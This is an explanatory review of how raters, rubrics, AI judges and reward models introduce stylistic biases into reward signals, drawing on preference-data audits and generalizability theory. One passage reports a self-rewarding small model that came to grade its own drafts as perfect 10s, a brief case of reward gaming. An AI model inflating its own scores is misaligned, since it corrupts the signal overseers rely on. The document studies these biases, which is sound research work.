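### Raters can only choose between the answers they see

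A rater's taste enters the data only if the two answers differ in a feature the rater cares about. If both use bold type, the label carries no information about whether the rater likes bold type. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, the features on which its pairs differ, from its expressed preferences, the features that predict the labels.

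PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the choice of answer pairs matters. Both gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew answers from 21 language models, and the resulting pairs differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and its pairs differ more in topic and content. Developers who collect answers from many chatbots may therefore be unintentionally asking raters to judge style.

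### Finding the preferences in a dataset

Movva and colleagues also developed a method for finding both kinds of preference without a list of suspects. It has four stages:

1. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's represents the difference between them.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from a limited set of features. Each dataset gets 32 features, of which about four are active in any one pair.
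3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with its actual values.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the labels while holding length constant:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(a + b × z + c × difference in length)

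Here z is the feature's value for the pair and b is its effect. The first three stages don't use the labels, so developers can check which preferences a dataset can measure before paying anyone to rate it.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They measured prediction by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. A few describable features thus achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In 60.4% of cases, at least one of a pair's active features also matched the rater's written explanation, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

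### Datasets and raters disagree

Structured formatting and direct, relevant answers tended to win in all the datasets. Most other preferences were specific to one or a few of them. The table gives some examples, with the change in win rate in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
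| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's preference data) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |

Some preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes raise an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone is a strong advantage on LMArena but the biggest disadvantage in PRISM. Developers often train on a mix of such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model unexpectedly.

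These effects are correlations, so the obvious explanation for them can be wrong. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower win rate, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on these labels might still learn to penalise the topic even when it is relevant.

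Raters within one dataset disagree too. Community Alignment records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate each feature's effect b separately for each rater. The standard deviation of b across raters was 0.42 for paragraphs against lists, almost twice that of any other feature. Raters preferred lists overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each rater their own weight for this feature, learned from up to 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC for predicting their other choices by up to 1.1%.

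A single reward model trained on everyone's labels would mostly learn the majority's taste for lists. The raters' disagreement is visible here, but a taste they all shared would not show up as disagreement, even in the fuller statistical models of raters in later sections.

### Changing the labels

Movva and colleagues also tested whether they could use a feature they had found to change what a reward model learns. LMArena users often preferred answers that complied with harmful requests over answers that refused them. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its performance on other questions did not change significantly.

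The experiment is good evidence that the method can find the labels that cause a particular fault. It is less clear how to apply the method to style. Developers can usually say which answer to a harmful request raters should have preferred, but if they reversed votes for bullet points, they would be replacing the raters' taste with their own.

### Preferences as written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes another way to summarise preference data. Some developers write a "constitution", a list of principles that a language model uses to label pairs. The method works backwards from existing labels to a constitution. A language model proposes principles that might explain the raters' choices, an algorithm groups similar ones and keeps one from each group, and the researchers test these against the data and discard those that do poorly. The aim is to find at most n principles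 that let a language model reproduce as many of the original labels as possible.

The list of principles that Inverse Constitutional AI produces is easy to read, and anyone can check how well it reproduces the labels. But agreement with the labels is a poor guide to rare preferences, since a principle that applies to 1% of pairs can raise agreement by at most one percentage point. Movva and colleagues compared their own method with Inverse Constitutional AI, and theirs found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. It also found that LMArena users preferred harmful answers to refusals, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

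Neither method is well suited to finding a taste that is both slight and rare. An 80% chance of telling a 52.4% preference from an even split requires about 3,400 independent comparisons in which the answers differ in the relevant attribute. If only 1% of pairs differ in it, the dataset needs about 340,000 comparisons. The sparse autoencoder has only 32 features for a whole dataset, so it is also unlikely to have one for a single word such as "goblin".

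## What do rubrics, AI judges and reward models add of their own?

Even if human raters had no stylistic preferences, a rubric, an AI judge or the reward model itself could introduce some into the reward signal. Developers often have an AI judge score answers against a rubric, either to label preference data or to supply the reward directly.

### Criteria and weights

A common way to turn a rubric into a reward is to add up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divide by the total weight. Suppose criterion i has weight wᵢ, and a stylistic attribute raises the chance of meeting it by δᵢ. The attribute's bias strength is then

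bias strength = (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₖδₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. One requires engaging language, and a joke makes an answer 20 percentage points more likely to meet it, so jokes have a bias strength of 0.02. The other nine require the answer to mention particular facts. If an extra paragraph makes an answer 3 points more likely to meet each of these nine, extra paragraphs have a bias strength of 0.027. By the amplification formula with β = 0.01, jokes would rise from 1% of answers to 7%, and extra paragraphs from 1% to 13%.

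A developer who reads this rubric will notice the word "engaging" but may miss the larger preference for length, which is spread thinly over nine criteria. The rubrics in *Reward Bias Substitution* have much the same structure. Some of the preference for length is legitimate, since extra paragraphs may contain facts that the reader wanted, but it becomes a problem when the judge also rewards padding.

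### Scales, long rubrics and sample verdicts

Scores can also depend on details of the rubric that have nothing to do with quality, such as whether the top mark is 5 or 1. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on the scale but not the descriptions, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6. If a judge followed the descriptions, each answer's converted score would match its score on the original scale.

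Judges don't fully reproduce their own scores even when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric twice. They measured

excess disagreement = agreement between two identical runs − agreement between original and reversed runs

On a benchmark of summaries, the judge Gemma-4-31B gave the same score in 97.7% of cases when the rubric stayed the same and in 80.8% when the scale was reversed, a drop of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4 had nearly the same agreement after reversal, 81.9%, but it agreed with itself only 86.2% of the time when the rubric stayed the same, so its drop was about 4 points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations, and by more than 2 points in 30.

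Training depends on the differences between rewards, so a bias toward high numbers would be harmless if it moved every score by the same amount. But reversing the scale can change which answers rank highest. On one benchmark, it changed the top-ranked system for two of the seven judges.

For six of the seven judges, reversal had the least effect when they checked a summary's claims against its source, and the most when they rated coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they have something external to check. However, safety was also among the most affected qualities, despite fairly explicit criteria. If Kim and colleagues are right, stylistic criteria are especially vulnerable, because a judge can't check whether an answer is "engaging" against a source text. Averaging the scores from both directions brought them closer to human ratings in 13 of 14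 cases, but the improvements were small and each answer had to be scored twice.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, also found that judges tend to be more lenient about a rule when it belongs to a longer list. In one example, an AI model's reply to a parent described melatonin as generally safe for 10-year-olds and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the reply against the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long set of rules for model behaviour that includes this one.

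Every judge that Liao and colleagues tested became less consistent as the list of rules grew. Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did. The published examples concern rule violations, not style, but a developer who adds "do not reward padding" to an already long rubric should still check that the judge applies it.

Developers may also include sample verdicts in the judge's instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) compared sets of samples with different shares of acceptances, using answers to questions about videos. When the samples were balanced or mostly rejections, the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. When most were acceptances, it accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on the other, 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. Only one set leaned towards acceptance, so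 something else about its samples could be responsible. Samples might also teach a stylistic preference, for instance if every accepted answer had headings, but the experiment did not vary style.

### What a judge prefers without being told

Without a rubric, any preference has to come from the judge. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had the small model Qwen3.5-2B grade its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and used the grades as rewards. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they ended with very different styles and personalities. Their outputs included declarations of love for the universe and strings of hyphenated nonsense. In one run, the model began calling its answer "a complete and well-structured draft" worth 10 out of 10.

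Zhong describes this as a toy project. The judge was also the policy, so its standards could change during training, which would not happen with a separate, fixed judge.

AI judges can have much more uniform tastes than people. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared human and AI verdicts on 60 pairs of stories. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering. People preferred that story 55.2% of the time, while the combined verdict of several AI judges favoured it in 59 of the 60 pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the human rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2 and the judges' rate to a gap of 4.1.

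Combining several judgements into one verdict hides disagreement, so the two rates are not fully comparable. But the individual judge configurations also favoured the reasoning model, on average in 87% to 99% of decisive comparisons, compared with 58% of human votes on the same qualities. Familiarity does not seem to explain the judges' preference, because the reasoning models' stories were less predictable to one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, than the other stories. It is unclear which features of the stories do explain it.

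### Changing one feature at a time

To find out which features sway a judge, researchers have to change them deliberately. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 12 biases in a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. The researchers started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. For biases such as length, formatting and confident tone, a language model removed the feature from the answer people preferred and added it to the other. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers kept only the pairs where it still agreed with the original human preference.

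They tested seven general-purpose models as judges, four models with special training as judges, and seven reward models. Their main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. The table gives some examples, all in per cent:

| Judge or reward model | Correct before the change | Overturned by length | Overturned by formatting | Overturned by confident tone | Overturned, all biases |
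|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 12.3 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 (trained as a judge) | 66.1 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 83.0 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 83.1 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 23.3 |

The last two rows show why developers can't rely on accuracy to rule out a bias. The two reward models were equally accurate on the original pairs, but the changes overturned twice as many of the second one's verdicts. Models specially trained as judges were generally easier to sway than the best general-purpose ones. All these models are more than a year old, and newer judges may be harder to sway.

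The percentages overstate the effect of bias, because rewriting an answer can change a verdict for other reasons. Across all biases, 288 of the Skywork model's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 243 went from wrong to right. The difference is 1.5% of all pairs and could be due to chance. For Prometheus, the counts were 1,251 and 352, a difference of 20%.

However, counting verdicts misses shifts in reward too small to change the winner. The Skywork model's average lead for the better answer fell from 9.15 to 8.54 after the changes. Reinforcement learning responds to such shifts even if the better answer still wins. The benchmark may also underestimate tastes that judges share, because the researchers discarded pairs in which Gemini favoured the worse answer after rewriting.

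### Starting from disagreements with people

JudgeBiasBench tests a list of known biases. *Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for biases without such a list. The method has three steps:

1. It collects cases in which people and AI judges disagree, and looks for describable features that could explain the disagreements.
2. It takes cases in which they agree, changes one of these features, and counts how often the judge reverses its verdict.
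3. It uses a regression to subtract the estimated effect of each feature from later verdicts, without retraining the judge.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports on a study that used 1,830 unanimous mismatches between people and judges from five public datasets. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. A focus on implementation reversed an average of 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. The article's introduction gives 28.6% as the mean for all five features, but the mean of the five averages is about 16%. In a separate test, changing the length of answers reversed 36.6% of verdicts. The regression corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts that the biases caused.

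The search starts from disagreements between judges and people, so it is suited to finding tastes that only the judges have and is unlikely to find tastes that both share.

### A judge's character and its own kind

Developers now train models to have particular characters, and a model's character could affect how it judges. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories, and found that the judge's character shifted the scores. The shift could reflect strictness rather than taste, since a stricter character could lower every story's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own model family. They were no better at recognising the character of the model that wrote a story when it came from their own family.

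Judges may react more strongly when told who wrote a text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that judges gave the same texts higher scores under human names than under the names of AI models. Judges also tended to favour text from their own model family when it carried that family's name, though Anthropic's Sonnet gave itself lower scores.

The effect of an author's name often depended on the text. The part that stayed the same across texts made up 57% of the bias for OpenAI's Sol and 62% for Google's Argon, but only 19% for Sonnet, so an average over many texts would miss most of Sonnet's bias. Developers can avoid this problem by hiding the author's name, but a judge might still recognise a model by its style.

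### What reward models inherit

A reward model starts with whatever its underlying language model has already learned. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open reward models using word lists validated by psychologists. The reward models differed significantly in the human values they favoured, and the researchers trace such differences to the underlying language models. They studied values, but a reward model could inherit a taste in style the same way. The link between reward and likelihood in *One Bias After Another* may be an example.

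Reward models may also give too little weight to the request. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* reports that removing the problem statement hardly changed the scores of solutions, while altering the numbers or disrupting the reasoning changed them significantly. A reward model that barely uses the question is unlikely to judge well whether a numbered list or a long explanation suits it.

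### Shortcuts learned from the data

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), writing on OpenAI's alignment blog, acknowledge that reward models can pick up "superficial stylistic preferences" and quirks of labelling from their training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined how this happens. For PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed, they trained a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each pair of answers appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from the other five. They then calculated

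counterfactual memorisation = average probability of the rater's choice when the pair was in the training data − the same average when it was not

If reward models gave the rater's choice a probability of 90% after training on the pair but 40% otherwise, memorisation would be 0.5, the difference between the two. The models would have learned the result for that pair without learning a rule that would have predicted it.

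PRISM contains answers from many language models, and the model that wrote an answer was one of the best predictors of memorisation. The reward models received only the text, so they must have learned differences in how the language models write. They gave higher scores to answers from models that people generally preferred, and did badly on unseen pairs in which one of those models lost. This shortcut works well within PRISM, but elsewhere it could reward a policy for sounding like a popular model.

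Every answer in Community Alignment came from one model, so the reward models could not use this shortcut. They memorised the choices of people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or choice of topics that would explain this. Unlike the other participants, nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

The reward models favoured longer and more compliant answers in pairs they had not seen, and had to memorise exceptions, such as a one-word answer that won. When a policy trains against a reward model, its answers are new to the reward model, so the memorised exceptions help little and the general preference for longer answers remains. Good accuracy on the training data would hide this problem.

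These results are associations and do not prove what causes a given score. The estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. The reward models were built from a 1-billion-parameter language model, but a smaller experiment with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

### Do labelled scores measure what their labels claim?

Some reward models split the score into named parts, which should make such shortcuts easier to see. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, which has 19 outputs, called heads, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network sets the weight of each head in the final reward. In principle, a developer could check whether an answer scored well because it was correct or because it was long.

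The heads' names can mislead, however, because each head learned to predict only one kind of rating from one dataset. ArmoRM's code on Hugging Face lists two helpfulness heads, one for HelpSteer and one for UltraFeedback. The "readability" head applies to code. All 19 heads are weighted sums of the same internal features, since the developers trained only the last layer. If long, well-formatted answers received high helpfulness ratings in the data, a helpfulness head can learn to reward length and formatting.

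An audit of the heads therefore needs answers that people rated separately for several qualities. The auditor selects pairs that differ greatly in one quality and hardly at all in the others, then checks whether the head named for that quality predicts the difference better than the other heads do. Ordinary preference pairs are a poor test because a more helpful answer is often clearer and more accurate too, so several heads could predict the winner without measuring different things. An accurate final reward doesn't show that the heads are named correctly either, because the extra network can combine badly named heads into a useful total.

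Sodhi and colleagues' method, ARGO, uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a written rubric. If the rubric is faithful, it will include the reward model's stylistic preferences, but developers will at least be able to read them.

### Telling the sources apart

If a finished reward model favours lists, the preference may come from the rubric, the judge or the reward model itself. Developers can look for the source by changing one of these and holding the other two constant. Kim and colleagues changed the rubric by reversing the scale, and kept the judge and answers the same. Garg changed the judge by giving identical stories to different characters. To test the reward model, developers could train several from different language models on the same labels. Verhoeven and colleagues instead kept the language model the same and varied the training pairs, which isolates the influence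 of the data.

Changing one source at a time can still miss a preference that depends on a combination. Imagine that two judges each apply two rubrics, and that adding a list to an answer changes the score by these amounts:

| | Rubric A | Rubric B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Judge 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If a developer starts with judge 1 and rubric A, changing only the judge or only the rubric makes no difference. The strong preference appears only when judge 2 uses rubric B. Real judges do react differently to the same change of rubric. On the summarisation benchmark, reversing the scale caused 2.7 points of excess disagreement for one judge and 24.9 for another.

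Developers therefore need to test the combinations. With two rubrics, two judges and two underlying language models, that means training eight reward models and measuring the bias strength of lists in each. They also need to repeat some runs unchanged, because a judge's scores can differ between identical runs.

If the preference for lists appears in all eight, the judges and language models may share it, or the answers with lists may be better. Having people label the same pairs would narrow this down. If people don't prefer lists, the preference probably came from the automated part of the process. If people also prefer lists, the developers still have to find out whether the lists helped readers or only looked good.

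## How does generalizability theory separate raters, style and content?

Testing combinations of judges, rubrics and language models produces a large table of scores, and developers have to work out how much of the variation comes from each source. Educational testing has long had the same problem, because essay scores vary with both the topic and the marker. The standard solution is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 monograph. Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is the most extensive modern treatment. The theory splits the variance in scores into parts with different causes. It can separate style from content only when raters have scored the same content in more than one style.

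### Splitting a score into parts

Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus a single random error. Generalizability theory divides that error by source. The analyst first names the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores should tell apart, such as the students in an essay exam. Other conditions that could affect the score, such as the essay topic or the rater, are called facets. Brennan (1992), in the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, stresses that the analyst decides which conditions are acceptable. One analyst may accept only college instructors with a PhD in English as raters, and another only high school teachers, so one analyst's results may be of little use to the other.

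For a reward signal, the object can be an answer's content, with style version and rater as facets. Suppose developers prepare each piece of content in several styles, and every rater scores every version. This is called a crossed design, and it allows the analyst to write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + content + style + rater + (content × style) + (content × rater) + (style × rater) + residual

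The content term is high for content that does well across all styles and raters. The style term is high for a style that raters as a group prefer, and the rater term reflects severity. The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. For example, style × rater is positive when one rater likes a style more than the other raters do. The residual contains the interaction of all three and any error that the design does not track. If these effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

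σ²(score) = σ²(c) + σ²(s) + σ²(r) + σ²(cs) + σ²(cr) + σ²(sr) + σ²(csr)

The seven terms on the right are the variance components. Estimating them is the first stage of the analysis, known as a G study (G for generalizability). The estimates come from mean squares, which an analysis of variance calculates for each effect. For style, the formula is

σ²(s) = [MS(s) − MS(cs) − MS(sr) + MS(csr)] / (number of contents × number of raters)

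MS(s) is larger when the styles' average scores are further apart. These averages can also differ because a style happened to suit these particular contents or raters, so the formula subtracts the mean squares for the style-by-content and style-by-rater interactions. Subtracting both removes the residual twice, but MS(s) contains it only once, so the last term adds it back once.

The second stage, a D study (D for decision), uses the components to predict how well other designs would work. The analyst divides each source of error by the number of conditions that the final score averages over. If the final score for a piece of content averages over n_s styles and n_r raters, then

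error = σ²(cs)/n_s + σ²(cr)/n_r + σ²(csr)/(n_s × n_r)

generalizability coefficient = σ²(c) / (σ²(c) + error)

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often aim for at least 0.8. This formula covers only relative error, which affects how the contents compare with one another. It omits rater severity and the average effect of a style because they raise or lower every content's score equally. Those effects matter when a developer compares scores with a fixed threshold. Bradley-Terry reward models use only differences between scores, so relative error is usually the relevant kind.

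### An invented example of shared taste

The following numbers are invented, and the style versions are treated as a random sample from the many styles in which someone could write an answer.

| Component | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.50 | Some content is better than other content |
| Style | 0.10 | Raters as a group prefer some styles |
| Content × style | 0.05 | Some styles suit some content better |
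| Content × rater | 0.10 | Raters disagree about the content |
| Style × rater | 0.08 | Raters have individual tastes in style |
| Residual | 0.30 | Everything else |

Preference data normally contains each answer in only one style. Suppose five raters score every answer. An analyst who doesn't know the styles can estimate the variance between answers and the variance from raters disagreeing about them. The variance between answers is 0.65, the sum of content, style and their interaction. The variance from disagreement is 0.48, the sum of the remaining three components, and falls to 0.096 after averaging over five raters. The coefficient is therefore 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.096), or 0.87, which most researchers would consider good. But content explains only 0.50 / 0.746, or 0.67, of the variance in the mean scores.

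Hiring more raters improves both figures without closing the gap between them:

| Raters per answer | Generalizability coefficient | Share of variance due to content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.77 |

Averaging the scores of 50 raters makes them almost perfectly reproducible, but it removes only the effect of individual tastes. Nearly a quarter of the variance in the averaged scores still comes from style or its interaction with content, and the analyst cannot detect this from the one-style data.

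Deliberately varying the style reveals the problem without requiring more ratings. If ten raters each scored one version of each answer, the share due to content would be 0.72. If five raters instead scored each piece of content in the same two styles, the share would rise to 0.87 with the same ten ratings per piece. The crossed data also gives separate estimates for shared taste (0.10) and individual taste (0.08).

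A variance component has two disadvantages for finding a particular stylistic habit. It has no sign, so a style component of 0.10 does not reveal which styles raters preferred. It also depends on how common an attribute is. If a fraction p of answers has an attribute with bias strength D, the attribute contributes

variance = p × (1 − p) × D²

With D = 0.2 and p = 1%, this variance is about 0.0004, too small to notice next to a content variance of 0.50. Yet in the earlier training example, the same preference could raise a habit from 1% to 36% of answers. If developers build data in which half of the versions have the attribute, its variance rises 25-fold to 0.01. But they are then making a fixed comparison between two known versions, so the bias strength is more informative than the variance.

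### When a facet has only one condition

The difficulty with one-style data is an instance of what Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls "the problem of one". If a study includes only one condition of a facet, the analyst cannot separate that facet's effects from the object of measurement. Brennan's main example is an exam in which all students write on the same topic. Some may have been lucky with the topic, but the analysis counts that luck as writing ability, so the coefficient comes out too high.

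Giving every answer the same house style would have a similar result. Shared taste could no longer give any answer a general advantage, but some contents would still suit the house style better than others. In the invented example, five raters would give a coefficient of 0.87, but the correct figure for content across all styles is 0.79.

More data does not help, and neither does repeating the study with a different topic each time. Brennan points out that testing programmes sometimes cite many such studies, all with high correlations between raters, as evidence that their scoring is reliable. Those correlations are all too high because each study uses only one topic. An additional study, possibly a much smaller one, can help if the same students write on at least two topics. A developer could likewise keep a large one-style dataset and estimate the effect of style from a small crossed sample.

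Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, show how large the effect of a hidden facet can be. They had 30 students of Mandarin at US colleges each write two stories and two email replies. Two trained human raters and seven AI models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the 120 texts. The researchers then calculated the reliability of one rater's score in two ways, for that topic only and for any topic of the same type:

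| Raters and task | That topic only | Any topic |
|---|---|---|
| Human, stories | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Human, emails | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| AI, stories | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| AI, emails | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Emails were scored more reliably than stories in the first column and less reliably in the second. Raters agreed about who had done well on each email, but students' performance depended heavily on which email they were answering, so much of what the raters agreed on would change with a different email.

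The human raters were more consistent overall than the AI models. With two topics of each type and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for the models. The models differed less than the people in average severity, but they disagreed more about which students wrote better. For emails, adding a second AI rater to a team of one person and one AI rater lowered the coefficient, because it reduced the human's share of the combined score from a half to a third. The study used old models and only 30 students, so the exact figures may not carry over to current judges.

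### An audit of twelve AI judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a much larger crossed study. Twelve AI judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, three times each. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from a public collection, but the twelfth could not because its provider had withdrawn access by then. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

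The judges differed widely in severity. On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all twelve judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Constant differences in scores don't affect correlation, so a developer who chose between judges by correlation would miss the largest difference between them. For comparison, the two trained people who scored each set of English essays differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale.

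The variance components for the Portuguese essays were as follows:

| Component | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay (among those on the same topic) | 56.7% |
| Judge (severity) | 16.7% |
| Judge × essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 7.8% |
| Topic | 3.5% |
| Judge × topic | 1.0% |

If one judge scores every answer, its severity cancels out when a developer compares two of them. Its individual taste in style does not cancel out, and would be part of the 14.3% for judge × essay, along with everything else that makes judges rank essays differently. A taste shared by all twelve judges would be part of the 56.7% for essays. The audit could not separate that shared taste from writing quality, because each essay had only one version.

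These components give a coefficient of 0.72 for one judge scoring once and 0.98 for the average of all twelve judges over three rounds. The panel's ranking of essays on one topic would therefore be almost perfectly reproducible, even though no judge correlated above 0.56 with the human scores. Errors in the human scores explain some of that shortfall. The scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and Sunkavalli had no second human score to check them against. For the English essays, which had two trained raters, the best judges came much closer to human levels of agreement.

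Sunkavalli also tested whether repetition makes a single judge more accurate. Nine judges reached 0.80 on a measure of self-agreement after scoring once, and the other three did after scoring twice. Much of the remaining inconsistency came from the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Averaging repeated scores made them stable but brought them no closer to the human standard. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's scores were further from one human's scores than the second human's were.

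Severity also shifted between older and newer versions of a model in all five pairs that Sunkavalli compared. Scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. Amazon's Nova Lite became 125 points more lenient, while Claude Opus became 19 points harsher and Meta's Llama 71 points harsher. Agreement with people also changed in at least four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would drift.

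Shifts like these could give a reward model a stylistic preference that no judge has. A developer might score one model's answers with the older version of a judge and a second model's with the newer, harsher version, then train a reward model on the combined scores. If the first model uses more bold type, bold type will correlate with higher scores. Scoring both answers in a pair with the same version avoids this.

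The audit's results on halo are less certain. The judges gave each Portuguese essay five separate scores, for qualities such as grammar and argument. Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model of raters, to remove the effects of essay quality and rater severity, and then measured how strongly a judge's five scores were still correlated. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 for the AI judges and 0.15 for the human raters, which suggested that a general impression of the essay influenced the AI judges' separate scores more than the humans'.

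But the human figure came from the English essays, which had a different rubric. When Sunkavalli had the AI judges score two sets of English essays on the same qualities as the human raters, the result reversed, and the judges showed less halo than the humans. On the first set, the judges' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The human raters' figures had also risen sharply, simply because the new analysis included the judges. Sunkavalli considers the question open. In a further test, asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo. Halo matters for style because an attractive layout could raise an answer's score for accuracy.

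Other studies also find that the choice of judge matters more than the wording of the instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed safety ratings of 141 chatbot answers. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%, but the prompts were only paraphrases that kept the same rubric. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found a larger effect when some prompts were more detailed than others. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

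How much raters disagree also depends on what they judge. Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, had three people, GPT-4 and an older machine-learning system score teachers' comments on classroom videos. The variance in raters' severity was 0.25 for comments on the students' ideas and 6.34 for comments on how the teacher responded to those ideas, a task that left more to interpretation. GPT-4 was the most lenient rater on both tasks. Scores on stylistic criteria such as "engaging" may also depend on the rater in this way.

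### Comparing models instead of answers

The results of a G study also depend on the object of measurement. Sunkavalli's object was the essay, but benchmarks use judges to compare whole AI systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, therefore makes the system the object. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each, on questions from several benchmarks. A system's score averages over many questions, so luck with individual questions matters less and less as the benchmark grows. With a single judge, the coefficient approaches

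ceiling = σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

The number of questions does not appear in this formula. Asking more questions will not remove a judge's particular liking for one system. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions, the ceiling was 0.60, and reaching 0.8 with 30 questions would take 25 judges. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.80 and the number of judges needed fell to five.

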